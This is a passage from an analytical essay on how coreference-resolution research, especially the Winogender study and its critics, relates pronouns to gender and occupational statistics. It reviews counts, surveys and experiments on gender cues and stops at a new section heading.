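The first figure is about people. The percentages come from the Current Population Survey, a survey of American households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Jobs that have become less male-dominated* (2005) describes such figures in terms of workers "of a particular sex", but it also uses "men" and "women" and refers readers to an article on occupations that are becoming "more gender-neutral". The Bureau therefore doesn't draw a sharp line between sex and gender, and neither term refers to pronouns. Strictly, the comparison is between a word and a worker's recorded sex. Critics who say it is between a word and social gender are simplifying a little, though recorded sex and social gender presumably coincide for most workers.

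The percentages also don't show how many people are involved. Women's participation in automobile body repair rose sharply between 1983 and 2002, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but only about 5,000 women did this work in 2002. The Winogender correlations treat every occupation as one point, so a large occupation such as "manager" has no more influence on them than a small one.

#### The Bergsma-Lin counts

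The second figure is about words. Bergsma and Lin (2006), in *Bootstrapping Path-Based Pronoun Resolution*, started with 85 gigabytes of news articles collected from the web over a year. They had no texts of that size in which people had marked the pronouns' referents, so they needed a way to guess them.

Their method relies on the grammatical connection, or path, between two words. In "John needs his friend", "his" usually refers to John. In "John needs his support", it usually refers to someone else, because people don't normally need their own support. To find out which paths connect expressions for the same person or thing, Bergsma and Lin first looked at sentences with a pronoun at each end of the path. For every path *p* they calculated

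*C*(*p*) = *N*<sub>S</sub>(*p*) / (*N*<sub>S</sub>(*p*) + *N*<sub>D</sub>(*p*)).

Here *N*<sub>S</sub> is the number of times the two pronouns belonged to the same group, such as "he" and "his", and *N*<sub>D</sub> is the number of times they belonged to different groups, such as "I" and "his". A path with 90 matches and 10 mismatches would have a value of 0.9. Bergsma and Lin assumed that paths with high values connect coreferring expressions. Each time such a path connected a noun to a form of "she", they counted the noun as feminine once.

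The "gender" of a noun in this list is therefore the shares of its pronouns that are masculine, feminine, neuter ("it") and plural ("they"). "Company", for example, is 98.1% neuter. A noun's feminine share can be low because the noun often goes with "he", or because it often goes with "it" or "they".

The counts also differ from employment figures in that they measure mentions rather than people. Bergsma and Lin give "president" as 94.1% masculine. A year of news mentions a few presidents repeatedly, and every mention that the method links to a pronoun adds to the total. Something similar probably affects "manager". In the news the word often means someone who runs a football or baseball team, while labour statistics also cover managers of shops and offices, who rarely make the news.

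Some of the connections are also wrong. The list gives "wife" as 9.9% masculine, probably because the method sometimes connected "his" to the wife when it referred to her husband. Bergsma and Lin's method scored 90.3% on a test of assigning gender to nouns, which was good for its time. But the masculine share for "wife" is almost twice the feminine share for "manager", 5.18%, so the figure for "manager" is only a rough estimate.

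Cao and Daumé III criticise how researchers use the list for names. The entry for "Bill Clinton" has 8,150 connections to "he" and 70 to "she", and the headings call these "male" and "female". They looked up 104 non-binary people from a Wikipedia list, mostly by first name because the full names were missing or too rare. Thirty-six go only by "she" or only by "he", and the counts pointed to the right pronoun for half of them. Of the 41 who go by "they", only about 5% came out as "plural". Non-binary people are a hard case, so these results don't measure the list's general error rate. But they show how counts of the pronouns news writers usually use with a name can mislead about a particular person with that name.

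Rudinger and colleagues correlate the programs' scores with these counts, which the programs take as input, and with the labour statistics. Only the second correlation requires an assumption about people, because the first compares pronouns in test sentences with pronouns in the news.

#### The programs' answers

For the third figure, Rudinger and colleagues write that "no managers are predicted to be female". The programs do not predict anyone's gender, so this presumably means that none of them linked a form of "she" to "the manager". The manager is the right antecedent in two of the four "she" sentences, so the three programs made at least six mistakes in total. This was also unusual for the neural program, which readily linked "she" to most occupations.

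Rudinger and colleagues present the fall from 38.5% to 5.18% to none as an example of how bias grows from one stage of a pipeline to the next. The programs never receive the employment figures, however, so only the fall from 5.18% to none happens between stages of the same pipeline. The difference between 38.5% and 5.18% is about news writing. Rudinger and colleagues found it for most of the sixty occupations, where the feminine share of the counts was lower than the share of women among workers. ("Doctor", for example, is only 9.2% feminine in the counts.)

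The last figure is also on a different scale, because the test contains equal numbers of "she" and "he" sentences. A program that made no mistakes would link "she" and "he" to the manager equally often, so half of its managers would count as female, well above the 38.5% in the labour statistics. A program whose answers matched the workforce exactly would have to get some sentences wrong. The employment figures may help to explain a program's errors, but they cannot define what an unbiased program would do on this test.

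Rudinger and colleagues give a partly mechanical explanation for the drop to zero. A program must decide for or against each antecedent, so a moderate preference can become an absolute one. If the program slightly favors the other person over the manager whenever the pronoun is "she", it will choose the other person every time, so the zero shows the direction of the preference but not its strength.

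### The charge in *WinoPron*

Before proposing their own measure of bias, Gautam and colleagues object to the use of pronouns "as a proxy for social gender". They write that Rudinger and colleagues correlated the "incorrect resolution" of masculine and feminine pronouns with US occupational statistics. They conclude that, by conflating lexical and social gender, the analysis has the same limitations as the data. It treats the grammatical cases of a pronoun as equivalent and covers only "he" and "she".

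The word "proxy" fits the comparison with the labour statistics and the gotcha labels, where "she" stands for women, but not the result that programs resolve many minimal pairs differently, which concerns only pronouns. The description of the correlations is slightly inaccurate, because Rudinger and colleagues did not correlate errors. The score for an occupation includes every link between the pronoun and the occupation, right or wrong. They used accuracy only to analyse the gotcha sentences.

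The conclusion doesn't follow from the conflation either. A researcher could keep words and people apart and still treat "he", "him" and "his" as one pronoun, or could equate every pronoun with a gender and still include "xe" as the pronoun of a third. Showing that researchers confused two kinds of gender therefore doesn't establish that they neglected grammatical case or used too narrow a range of pronouns. The range is also a little wider than the criticism suggests. The schemas contain "they", and Rudinger and colleagues report how often the programs linked it to the occupation, though they leave it out of the correlations and the gotcha comparison.

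In their discussion, Gautam and colleagues make a more moderate request, that future studies treat bias about pronouns as distinct from bias about social gender and "defend how and why pronouns are mapped to social gender". This implies that such a defence could exist, and their own summary of the earlier study suggests one. They write that Rudinger and colleagues used the "gendered associations" of pronouns to show that gender bias affects coreference, and a word can be associated with women without standing for any particular woman.

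### The schemas as a test of stereotypes about occupations

Cao and Daumé III compare several sentences in which a reader has to decide whose mother two people visited. In "John and Mary visited her mother", the names suggest that "her" means Mary. In "My brother and niece visited her mother", the lexical gender of "niece" suggests that "her" means the niece. In "The nurse and the actor visited her mother", neither noun is clearly female in meaning, so a reader who picks the nurse is relying on what people expect of nurses. Cao and Daumé III write that the Winogender study examined this last kind of case.

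They describe a reader who guesses each person's gender from the noun or name, then checks whether it matches the referential gender taken from the pronoun. In this account, the stereotype is attached to "nurse", and the pronoun reveals it. The experimenter chooses "she" or "he" and observes the response, as a tester does with tones in a hearing test, so the pronoun is a stimulus rather than a proxy.

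On this reading, the labour statistics matter less. They are a rough indicator of which stereotypes people hold, and a survey of what people expect of each occupation would be a better one. This reading also explains why the Winogender sentences can be useful even to someone who rejects the published analysis. The reader's only clues to gender are the pronoun and their own expectations, regardless of what the answers are later compared with.

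The best defence of the original study is that "she" can trigger a stereotype about women even if the word doesn't settle anyone's gender. For example, an editor who reads that "the manager" told a client about "her" new office might assume that the office must be the client's, because the editor believes managers are men. This mistake comes from a belief about women. The editor is reacting to the gender that the word suggests, so the mistake would be the same if the manager turned out to be a man who goes by "she" or a character in a novel.

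For this to work, "she" only needs a general connection with women. Devinney and colleagues consider pronouns one of the better proxies for gender in languages like English, particularly when a study includes more than "he" and "she", but they caution that people who share a pronoun do not all have the same gender. They also separate questions about individuals from questions about groups, and observe that large collections of text show how language produces gendered categories, not how individuals experience gender. Stereotypes are about categories, so pronouns may still be adequate for studying stereotypes even though they sometimes fail as a clue to an individual's gender.

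The harm doesn't depend on anyone's identity either. One use that worries Cao and Daumé III is extracting information from job applications with the help of coreference resolution. They are concerned about applicants who do not fit into two genders. But if the program fails to connect "she" with "the manager" in a reference letter, it may also miss the experience of any applicant whom the letter calls "she". Most of these applicants will be women, and the others will suffer the same harm.

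One objection is that a program, unlike the editor, may have no beliefs about women. When the rule-based program does not link "she" to "surgeon", it is using counts of pronouns, not information about women. A defender can reply that the counts come from the work of news writers, whose choices reflect who held these jobs and whom they thought worth mentioning. This is plausible, but the test sentences cannot confirm it because it is a claim about where the data came from.

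The objection is weaker against the claim that the programs' behaviour follows stereotypes. A program might link "she" to occupations less often because the word appeared less often in its training data, but that alone would not explain why the gap between "she" and "he" varies so much from one occupation to another. The variation in the scores, and their relation to the Bergsma-Lin counts, is good evidence that the programs associate particular occupations with particular pronouns. People can reasonably call such an association an occupational stereotype, just as they call a joke sexist without attributing beliefs to it.

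The defence doesn't cover the claim that the programs "reinforce and magnify" disparities in employment. That claim needs a comparison with the workforce on a common scale, which neither the manager example nor the correlation with the labour statistics provides. The pronoun counts may also explain most or all of that correlation.

### How often researchers separate words from people

Two groups of researchers have examined how published papers deal with gender. Cao and Daumé III randomly sampled 150 papers that mention "gender", dating from 1981 to 2019, from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics research. They recorded whether each paper dealt with linguistic gender, whether it dealt with social gender and, if both, whether it explicitly distinguished them.

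Only 27 papers dealt with both, and 3 of those (11%) made the distinction. Eighteen of the 27 were about coreference, and only one of these made the distinction, a 2012 study by Liane Guillou. The other two that did were Brian Larson's 2017 guidelines on using gender as a variable in language research and a 2018 paper by Zijian Wang and David Jurgens.

Many of the remaining papers were purely about grammar, such as noun classes in Arabic or Czech, or guessed the gender of authors from their writing. The question of whether a paper separated linguistic from social gender did not apply to them. Comparing the 3 papers that separated the two with all 150 would therefore be misleading, because the other 147 did not all confuse them.

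If the 27 papers are a random sample of their kind, the 95% confidence interval for the share that make the distinction runs from about 2% to 29%. For the 18 coreference papers, it runs from about 0.1% to 27%. The sample is good evidence that most papers did not make the distinction, but it is too small to show how rare the distinction is, or whether coreference papers make it less often than others. Two of the 9 other papers made it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

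The Winogender paper is in the sample, and Cao and Daumé III marked it as not separating linguistic from social gender. This is consistent with their reading of the schemas as a test of stereotypes, because the sentences can test a stereotype even if the article about them uses "female" for both pronouns and workers. However, the Winogender paper was the only coreference paper they did not mark as assuming that social gender is binary, and the only one they marked as considering singular "they" for a specific person or neopronouns. They marked the paper by Bergsma and Lin as not separating the two kinds of gender and as assuming that gender is binary and never changes.

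Devinney and colleagues reviewed 176 papers on gender bias in language software. They collected the first 126 in the summer of 2020, mostly from the bibliography of an earlier review. In September 2021 they searched three databases for papers from 2020 and 2021, found 85 suitable ones, and chose 50 at random. They read each paper for its explicit definitions and for what its methods implied about gender. A paper could fall into several categories.

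| | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only men and women | 118 | 41 |
| Does not clearly define gender | 62 | 24 |
| Uses pronouns as a proxy for gender | 34 | 18 |
| Uses occupations to measure bias | 22 | 16 |
| Compares results with real-world statistics | 1 | 2 |

Pronouns were a common proxy for gender, used in 27% of the papers in the first round and 36% in the second. The increase could be due to chance or to the different methods the two rounds used to find papers. Only 3 of the 176 papers made comparisons with real-world statistics. Rudinger and colleagues follow normal practice in using pronouns to study gender, but their comparison of pronouns with employment figures is unusual in the field.

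Devinney and colleagues also conclude that the papers "consistently" conflate social and linguistic gender. This finding is the closest to the charge against Winogender, but they give no count for it, so it can't be compared with Cao and Daumé III's 3 in 27. Among their examples are researchers who called the sentence "he gave birth" meaningless or nonsensical. The sentence is unusual, but trans men who go by "he" do give birth, so it seems meaningless only to someone who assumes that a pronoun establishes what kind of body a person has.

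The review also suggests why such assumptions persist. Some researchers wrote that they considered only two genders to follow the literature, and others to keep their work compatible with existing datasets. A widely used test can spread its categories in this way even among people who doubt them. About a fifth of the papers in the first round and a third in the second acknowledged that gender is not binary but did not adjust their methods.

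*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a broader review, covers 304 papers and finds that most treat gender as binary. It also finds that studies often define bias too narrowly, capturing only one of the ways it appears in language. The finding about binary gender is only indirect evidence about whether studies confuse pronouns with people, because a study can treat gender as binary and still keep the two separate.

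*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) reports that relatively few papers on gender bias go beyond a "folk understanding" of gender, in which two fixed genders follow from the body. Those that do are mainly about bias against LGBTQIA+ people, while most research on gender bias compares cisgender women with cisgender men. The paper doesn't support this assessment with a count. The newest papers in the two counted samples are from 2021, before most of the work on large language models, so the samples can't show whether researchers now separate pronouns from people more often.

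## How well a pronoun indicates a person's gender

A pronoun can set off a stereotype without revealing anyone's gender. But before a researcher can compare pronouns with a count of female workers, they have to reveal something about the gender of real people. Using them as a proxy in this way rests on three premises:

1. Each pronoun set goes with one gender.
2. Each person has one pronoun set.
3. Neither a person's gender nor their pronouns change with time or setting.

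Cao and Daumé III attribute assumptions like these to the "folk" view that gender is binary and fixed, and that gendered words match it perfectly. If that view were correct, one pronoun in one document would be enough to establish a person's gender permanently. A pronoun can be a useful proxy under much weaker assumptions, so its usefulness depends on how often each premise fails, and for whom.

### Pronoun sets and genders

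Joshua Raclaw interviewed 26 people who go by more than one pronoun set. Gautam lists how they described their own gender:

| Pronouns | Genders that the interviewees gave |
|---|---|
| she/they | woman, questioning woman, nonbinary woman, genderqueer woman, nonbinary, person |
| they/she | queer, genderfluid lesbian |
| he/they | man, genderqueer, person |
| they/he | nonbinary, nonbinary genderqueer |

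The interviewees who use "she/they" include women, nonbinary people and someone who gave their gender only as "person". This refutes a strict one-to-one match between pronouns and genders. It doesn't show how often the match fails, because all the interviewees use several sets of pronouns, while most people who go by "she" use no other.

Gautam also points out that the "she/they" and "they/she" groups have no description in common, and concludes that even the order of the pronouns carries meaning. That may be true, but the interviews are weak evidence for it. The "they/she" group gave only two descriptions, and the descriptions can overlap. Someone who answers "genderfluid lesbian" might also accept "nonbinary".

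*Pronouns and Gender in Language* (Conrod, 2020) reviews evidence that English pronouns depend on social categories, not on a person's "natural sex" as linguists used to say. People can call a ship "she", and some groups of gay friends use "she" for men. Hijras in India, whose long-established gender identity fits neither "man" nor "woman", express it partly through the gendered forms of Hindi and may switch between forms within a conversation. The linguist Sally McConnell-Ginet therefore proposed the term "notional gender" for what pronouns express, meaning the groups that a society recognises as men, women and people who are neither.

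These examples weaken the proxy less than they may seem to. The schemas test how pronouns are matched with people's occupations, so calling a ship "she" doesn't affect them. Gay men's use of "she" is expressive only because the word normally refers to women, so it depends on the regular connection between pronouns and gender.

### People with several pronoun sets

The Trevor Project's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* (2025) covers 12,174 transgender and nonbinary people aged 13 to 24 who took part in its 2024 U.S. National Survey. The Trevor Project is an American organisation that runs crisis services for LGBTQ+ young people. Only 32% of the participants used just "he" or just "she", and 15% used just "they". Another 26% combined "they" with "he" or "she", and 17% said they use all or any pronouns. The remaining 10% gave another pronoun, most often "it" or a version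 of "xe" or "ze", though a few said they use no pronouns and prefer their name.

At least 43% of this group therefore accept more than one set, and about two thirds use something other than just "he" or just "she". These figures can't be applied to the whole population or the workforce, because they exclude people who are not transgender or nonbinary, and participants were recruited through advertisements on social media. Even among transgender and nonbinary people, teenagers and young adults may use pronouns differently from older workers.

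People who go by several sets of pronouns may be referred to with more than one set on the same occasion. Gautam quotes messages about a friend who goes by "he" and "they". The writer first heard that "they" were in Paris, and two hours later reported that a waiter had smacked "him" with a clipboard. Gautam asks whether readers would apply stereotypes about men to this friend only when the pronoun is "he". The answer is unknown, but it would matter to anyone who uses pronouns to study stereotypes.

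A researcher can sometimes infer a person's gender correctly from a pronoun even if the person uses more than one set. If a text calls a woman who goes by "she" and "they" "she", the researcher would correctly infer that she is a woman. The same inference would be wrong if the person were nonbinary and went by both pronouns, and the text may contain nothing to distinguish the two cases.

### Changes with time and setting

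In linguistics, a form "indexes" a social fact when it points to that fact, as an accent can point to a region. Elinor Ochs distinguished direct from indirect indexing of gender. Indexing is indirect when a form expresses something else, such as an attitude or a social role, that people associate with women or men. According to *Pronouns as Social Practice* (King and King, 2026), Ochs counted pronouns among the very few direct indexes of gender. If that is right, a person's pronouns should stay the same whoever is listening.

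King and King argue that pronouns can also work indirectly. They draw on a survey of 55 nonbinary people in Switzerland, two focus groups, and Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall's view that identity takes shape in relations between people. Participants reported using different pronouns depending on the listener, the setting, the language and what they wanted from the conversation. They sometimes avoided coming out because it was "not worth the effort". Some hesitated to use nonbinary pronouns with a supervisor who openly supported nonbinary people.

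In such a case, the pronoun is better evidence about the workplace than about the employee. Colleagues may write "she" because the employee asked them to, but a researcher who therefore counts the employee as a woman will be wrong. The study is too small to show how common this is, and people who do not vary their pronouns may have had less reason to answer.

Conrod compares gendered pronouns with polite and familiar forms of address, such as French *vous* and *tu*. The choice between these forms depends on the relationship between two people, and Spanish speakers sometimes switch between the two forms in their language mid-conversation to sound friendlier or more authoritative. The comparison fits the Swiss participants well but fits most people less well, because most people are called "he" by everyone or "she" by everyone, while hardly anyone is called *tu* by everyone.

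The pronouns used for a person can also change over the years. In *Transgressing the binary*, Senko and Voigt (2025) analysed tweets about celebrities who had come out as transgender or nonbinary, to measure how far Twitter users adopted or rejected the celebrities' new names and pronouns. When tweets use different pronouns for the same person, the date or the writer's attitude may explain the difference, even if the person's gender has not changed. A transgender woman may have known that she was a woman long before anyone wrote "she" about her. Other people, whom Cao and Daumé III describe as genderfluid, have a gender that shifts with time or context.

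The language is changing too. Conrod asked people to rate how natural sentences sounded, such as "John is very forgetful. They never remember library due dates." Older participants gave lower ratings than younger ones when "they" referred to someone with a name. Age made no such difference when "they" referred to nobody in particular, or when the pronoun was "he" or "she". An older writer may therefore be more likely to use "he" or "she" for a named person who goes by "they".

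All three premises concern the person referred to, but the writer chooses the pronoun and may not know enough about that person to choose well. Goldenberg and Brubaker (2024) interviewed and observed American college students and recent graduates who were committed to using other people's preferred pronouns, and found that even they often did not know enough to do so consistently. Writers who care less about using the right pronouns presumably make more mistakes.

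### Misgendering

Misgendering, or getting someone's gender wrong when referring to them, can happen to anyone, on purpose or by accident. Cao and Daumé III mention e-mails to computer science professors that begin "Dear Sir", which misgender professors who are women, whether or not they are transgender.

Conrod uses politeness theory to explain the offence. In that theory, positive face is a person's wish that others think well of them and accept their self-image. A speaker who is unsure of someone's gender can offend by failing to acknowledge it or by getting it wrong. Speakers who worry more about failing to acknowledge it tend to guess, while those who worry more about getting it wrong tend to avoid pronouns or choose neutral ones. Speakers can also misgender someone deliberately, as an insult.

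Conrod notes that speakers who don't know a person's gender often choose "he" or "she" based on stereotypes. Such guesses matter for research as well as for manners. If a writer calls an unknown surgeon "he" for this reason, the pronoun is evidence of what the writer expects of surgeons, not of this surgeon's gender.

The Trevor Project survey is also the newest evidence on harm. The Trevor Project asked respondents how many people in their lives used the pronouns they wanted. Among those who answered "a lot" or "most/all", 11% had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 17% of the others. After adjusting for age, sexual orientation, gender identity, and race or ethnicity, the organization found that the odds of an attempt were 31% lower in the first group (95% confidence interval: 22% to 40%).

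This association does not show that correct pronouns alone prevent a third of suicide attempts. The unadjusted percentages imply odds about 40% lower (0.11/0.89 divided by 0.17/0.83 is 0.60), so the listed factors seem to account for part of the difference. Unlisted factors, such as how supportive a family is in general, could account for more of it. People who use the right pronouns are probably kinder in other ways too. People in distress may also notice or remember more disrespect.

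Zimman's *Pronouns Positionality and Power* also lists studies in which transgender people had higher self-esteem about their appearance and fewer negative feelings if others affirmed their identities, including through pronouns. Together with the survey, these studies make it likely that misgendering does some harm, though how much is uncertain.

The historian Susan Stryker, whom Cao and Daumé III quote, suggests that gender identity might best be described as how one feels about being called by a particular pronoun. If so, the pronouns people want are excellent evidence of their gender, because wanting them is part of what having that gender means. But texts record the pronouns that others use for people, which may not be the ones they want, and this makes texts least reliable for people whose pronouns are least common. In the Trevor Project's survey, only 46% of respondents said that a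 lot or most of the people in their lives respected their pronouns. The figure was 62% for those who went only by "he" or only by "she", and 38% for the rest.

### The defence that pronouns are a good approximation

Some researchers use gendered words while accepting that they are an imperfect guide to people's gender. *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that measures how often texts in 55 languages mention women and men. The program counts nouns such as "mother", "man" and "person", which the researchers have sorted into feminine, masculine and unspecified, but not pronouns. For example, "My mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine count.

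Muller and colleagues define social gender as a person's inner experience of gender, which they acknowledge can't be observed directly in text. They assume that the words they count can "approximate some important aspects of social gender" when comparing how often texts mention each group. In the English version of one collection of news sentences, 0.203% of the words were masculine and 0.166% feminine, so about 45% of the gendered nouns were feminine. One can conclude that these sentences mention men more often than women without knowing any particular person's gender.

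Pronouns can be a useful proxy for gender because most people are men who go by "he" or women who go by "she". A researcher with a million news articles cannot ask everyone in them about their gender, and refusing to count pronouns would leave real imbalances hidden. Even critics of the proxy use it when the imbalance is large. Cao and Daumé III examined the instructions that people follow when they mark coreference in texts, and found 37 examples with "he" and 9 with "she". They reasonably infer from these pronouns that the tasks are "mostly male-dominated" and that systems built on them will serve women badly.

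An invented example shows how much a small mismatch between pronouns and gender matters. Suppose an occupation has 10,000 workers, of whom 3,000 are women, 6,900 are men and 100 are nonbinary. News articles call 1% of the women "he" and 1% of the men "she". They call 60 of the nonbinary workers "she" and 40 "he". A researcher then counts everyone called "she" as a woman and everyone called "he" as a man.

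| | Women | Men | Nonbinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 3,000 | 6,900 | 100 |
| Called "she" | 2,970 | 69 | 60 |
| Called "he" | 30 | 6,831 | 40 |
| Put in the wrong group | 1% | 1% | 100% |

The researcher counts 2,970 + 69 + 60 = 3,099 women and estimates their share at 31.0%, when the true share is 30%. For most purposes, an error of one percentage point is harmless. Estimates from news articles usually have much bigger problems, such as bias in which workers the articles mention.

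The same rates distort the estimate more where women are rare. In an occupation with 200 women, 9,700 men and 100 nonbinary people, the researcher would count 198 + 97 + 60 = 355 women. The estimate would be 3.6% instead of 2%, almost twice the true share, mainly because 1% of the men is 97 people, nearly half the number of women. A correlation across many occupations would still hold if the rates were similar in all of them, but an estimate for a single occupation may be unreliable.

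The method misclassifies every nonbinary person. In the first occupation, it classifies 98% of the workers correctly, but about half of its errors (100 of 199) concern the 1% who are nonbinary. If the articles contained no mistakes about women and men, accuracy would rise to 99%, but every nonbinary worker would still be in the wrong group. These errors don't cancel out, so the researcher would estimate the number of nonbinary workers at zero no matter how many articles they read.

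Treating "they" as the pronoun of a third group would help only somewhat. Writers also use "they" for people whose gender they do not know, and only 15% of the respondents to the Trevor Project's survey went exclusively by "they". A nonbinary person who goes by "she" and "they" would often still be counted as a woman. Pronouns also cannot show how transgender women are treated in an occupation compared with other women, since both groups usually go by "she".

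Gautam makes a related moral objection to guessing people's gender or race from their names. The errors fall mostly on people whom research already misrepresents, and Gautam refuses to accept this as "collateral damage". High overall accuracy doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns whom the errors affect. But the objection doesn't show that an estimate of the share of women is badly wrong. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on whether a study is about women and men as large groups or about the people whom the approximation always misclassifies.

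### Sentences about nobody

The paramedic in a Winogender sentence exists only in that sentence and has no gender identity or second set of pronouns, so it seems that the pronoun can't misrepresent anyone's gender.

This is correct for individuals. Gautam gives the example "She went jet skiing and parasailing in Mallorca." The sentence is fine if the speaker is pointing at one of Gautam's colleagues, but it misgenders someone if the speaker is pointing at Gautam, who was also in Mallorca but doesn't go by "she". Whether a pronoun is wrong depends on the person it refers to, and in a test sentence there is no such person. The same is true of fiction. Cao and Daumé III mention that Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca* never gives the gender of the chef, and translators working in languages that require one have made different choices without misgendering anyone.

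The premises about one pronoun set per person and about change over time therefore do not matter inside a test sentence. The link between pronoun and gender does matter, but only in that the pronoun must bring a gender to mind. Conrod reviews experiments from the 1970s to 1990 on "he" as a supposedly neutral word for people in general. Readers were more likely to imagine a man when a text used "he" than when it used "they" or "he or she". The pronoun suggested a gender even though it referred to nobody in particular, which is good support for using pronouns to set off stereotypes.

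The objection doesn't apply to the labour statistics, because they count real people. All three premises matter again when a researcher compares a program's treatment of "she" with the percentage of women in a job, and the comparison has to rely on the approximation defence. That defence is adequate for a correlation across sixty occupations, but it can't support any conclusion about nonbinary workers, because the comparison leaves them out.

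Real people are also involved once a tested program is in use. A program that translates into English from a language that often omits pronouns usually has to supply one, and Cao and Daumé III warn that it may misgender the person in the text. A test with imaginary people can show that a program tends to make such errors, but not how many people they would affect.

Gautam also sees a problem in studies of imaginary people. Gautam considers it acceptable to study which names a program associates with "he" or with being male, but only "marginally acceptable" to treat invented people with certain names as exclusively female, because this reinforces the belief that names reveal gender. Gautam considers it unacceptable to draw conclusions about real people from their names alone. By the same standard, it is acceptable to report that a program links "he" to surgeons, but more doubtful to call every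 "she" in the test a woman. Gautam does not measure how much such labels influence anyone's beliefs, but naming the pronouns instead takes very little effort.

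## Which gender cues readers and coreference systems rely on

Unlike the Winogender sentences, ordinary text often indicates a person's gender with more than a pronoun. An article about a woman is likely to give her first name and may also call her "Mrs." or somebody's sister. To find out which of these cues people use to decide who a pronoun refers to, Cao and Daumé III removed them separately and in combination, then gave the altered texts to crowdworkers and five coreference systems.

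### Removing gender from a text

Cao and Daumé III named their data set MAP, short for Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun. Each item is a passage from Wikipedia with a pronoun and two names, and the task is to choose which name the pronoun refers to. An earlier data set of this kind, GAP, used only pairs of names with the same gender. Cao and Daumé III dropped this restriction to see what people do when gender can help.

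They illustrate their four edits with a passage about Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt, the younger sister of US President Lyndon B. Johnson. According to the passage, she worked at the Library of Congress in the 1930s, before her brother entered politics.

| Edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral pronouns | she, her | they, their (elsewhere also "xey" or "ze") |
| Names cut to an initial and a new surname | Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt; Lyndon B. Johnson | M. Booth; T. Schneider |
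| Neutral nouns | sister, brother | sibling |
| No titles | Mrs. | (nothing) |

After all four edits, M. Booth is the younger sibling of T. Schneider, the 36th President of the United States, and "they" worked at the library before "their sibling" entered politics.

The edited passage still contains the words "President of the United States", and many readers expect a president to be a man. No edit can remove such expectations, because almost any word might raise them. Cao and Daumé III therefore tried to measure their effect by comparing two versions of each passage. In the fully neutral version, "they" fits Booth and Schneider equally well, so an expectation about presidents doesn't help. The other version restores "she" and "her" but keeps the remaining edits, so a reader who expects a president to be a man can rule out Schneider and choose Booth. Since the names, nouns and titles are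 still neutral, Cao and Daumé III conclude that any difference between the two versions "can only be due to social gender stereotypes".

### What else the comparison could measure

As Cao and Daumé III say themselves, the conclusion depends on their classification of gender being complete. If all gender in a text is grammatical, lexical, referential or social, one can identify social gender by eliminating the other three. They hold that English has no grammatical gender, the edits remove lexical gender, and the only referential gender left is that of the pronoun.

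The term "social gender" causes difficulty because it can mean a person's actual gender as well as the expectations attached to a role. A reader who knows that the 36th president was Lyndon Johnson also knows that he was a man. That knowledge about one person rules out Schneider as well as a stereotype would. Cao and Daumé III anticipated this problem and asked the crowdworkers whether they recognised anyone in the passage, but in their main results they did not separate the workers who did.

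Even if the classification is complete, a passage with several pronouns can pose another difficulty. In the invented sentence "B. Hernandez blamed himself for the fire, but R. Modi said that she had left the stove on," grammar ties "himself" to Hernandez, so "she" is presumably Modi. Using neutral pronouns throughout would remove this clue. The reader compares one pronoun with another, which involves referential gender but no stereotype about anyone's role.

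Replacing "she" with "they" can also make the number of people unclear, since "they" might refer to Booth and Schneider together. Baumler and Rudinger's *WinoNB Dataset* adapts Winograd schemas to test whether coreference systems can tell singular from plural "they". The crowdworkers in the MAP experiment were less likely to be confused, because their instructions told them to expect singular "they" and neopronouns and gave examples of each.

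All three problems would make the difference between the versions larger than stereotypes alone would. Cao and Daumé III add their own reason to treat the measured effects as an upper bound. Writers choose a pronoun when they think readers will understand it. Someone who writes "John and Mary visited her mother" expects readers to tell from the names whose mother it was. If the two people were H. Martinez and R. Modi, the writer would probably have written "Modi's mother" instead. The edited texts are therefore more ambiguous than texts people would write without gender cues.

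The Johnson passage is less ambiguous than Cao and Daumé III suggest when they write that a reader of the fully neutral version must perhaps rely on sentence structure. A careful reader can work out without any gender cue that "they" refers to Booth, because Schneider became president and so is almost certainly the sibling who entered politics.

### Results for people and systems

The gender of the pronoun affected readers' accuracy most. The crowdworkers, who came from five English-speaking countries, were significantly less accurate when neutral pronouns replaced "he" and "she". With neutral pronouns, their accuracy was about the same whether or not the other gender cues were still in the text. This makes sense if readers use gender to match one expression with another, because "Rebekah" and "sister" give little help in interpreting "they". The workers' self-rated confidence followed the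 same pattern as their accuracy.

Cao and Daumé III conclude from the drop that gender-based inferences, "especially social gender stereotypes", play the most significant role. The drop is good evidence for gender-based inference in general but weaker evidence for stereotypes, because a reader of the original passage can match "she" with "Rebekah" without assuming anything about the gender of presidents.

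Names were the next most important cue. Accuracy was significantly lower without them than in the original texts. However, restoring names to texts in which only the pronouns were gendered made no significant difference, so the evidence is less consistent for names than for pronouns. How much a name helps also depends on the reader. In the paper's example "Liang and Aditya visited her mother", someone unfamiliar with Chinese and Indian names has little basis for deciding whom "her" refers to.

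Removing gendered nouns or titles had no significant effect on accuracy. However, only 3% of the passages had titles, while 49% had gendered nouns and all had names and pronouns. If a title raised accuracy by 20 percentage points wherever it occurred, removing every title would lower average accuracy by only 0.6 points, which would be very hard to detect. If gendered nouns had the same effect, removing them would lower it by 9.8 points. The experiment is therefore almost uninformative about titles, but it gives some evidence that gendered nouns did not have a large effect on average.

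Even for nouns, a small effect doesn't mean that readers ignore the cue. Someone who reads the Johnson passage with "sibling" in place of "sister" still sees the name "Rebekah". Cues often duplicate each other in this way, so removing one may change little even if readers would use it as their only cue.

The five systems included the neural program from the Winogender study and an earlier version of the rule-based one. All five were significantly less accurate than the crowdworkers, but their results mostly followed the same pattern, dropping sharply when the pronouns became neutral. The rule-based system also became significantly less accurate without the original names. This is unsurprising, because it looks up the gender of names in a list, and "T. Schneider" is unlikely to help with that.

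Cao and Daumé III infer that the systems rely heavily on gender. That is probably right, but part of the drop may have occurred because the systems didn't recognise neopronouns such as "xey" as pronouns. A system that doesn't recognise a pronoun can't link it to anyone, however little it relies on gender. When Cao and Daumé III ran the same systems on other texts, every system detected at least 95% of the "he" and "she" pronouns. On average, the systems detected about 90% of the instances of "they" but only about 13% of the neopronouns. Two of the Stanford systems never detected a neopronoun.

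### Pronouns that clash with a stereotype

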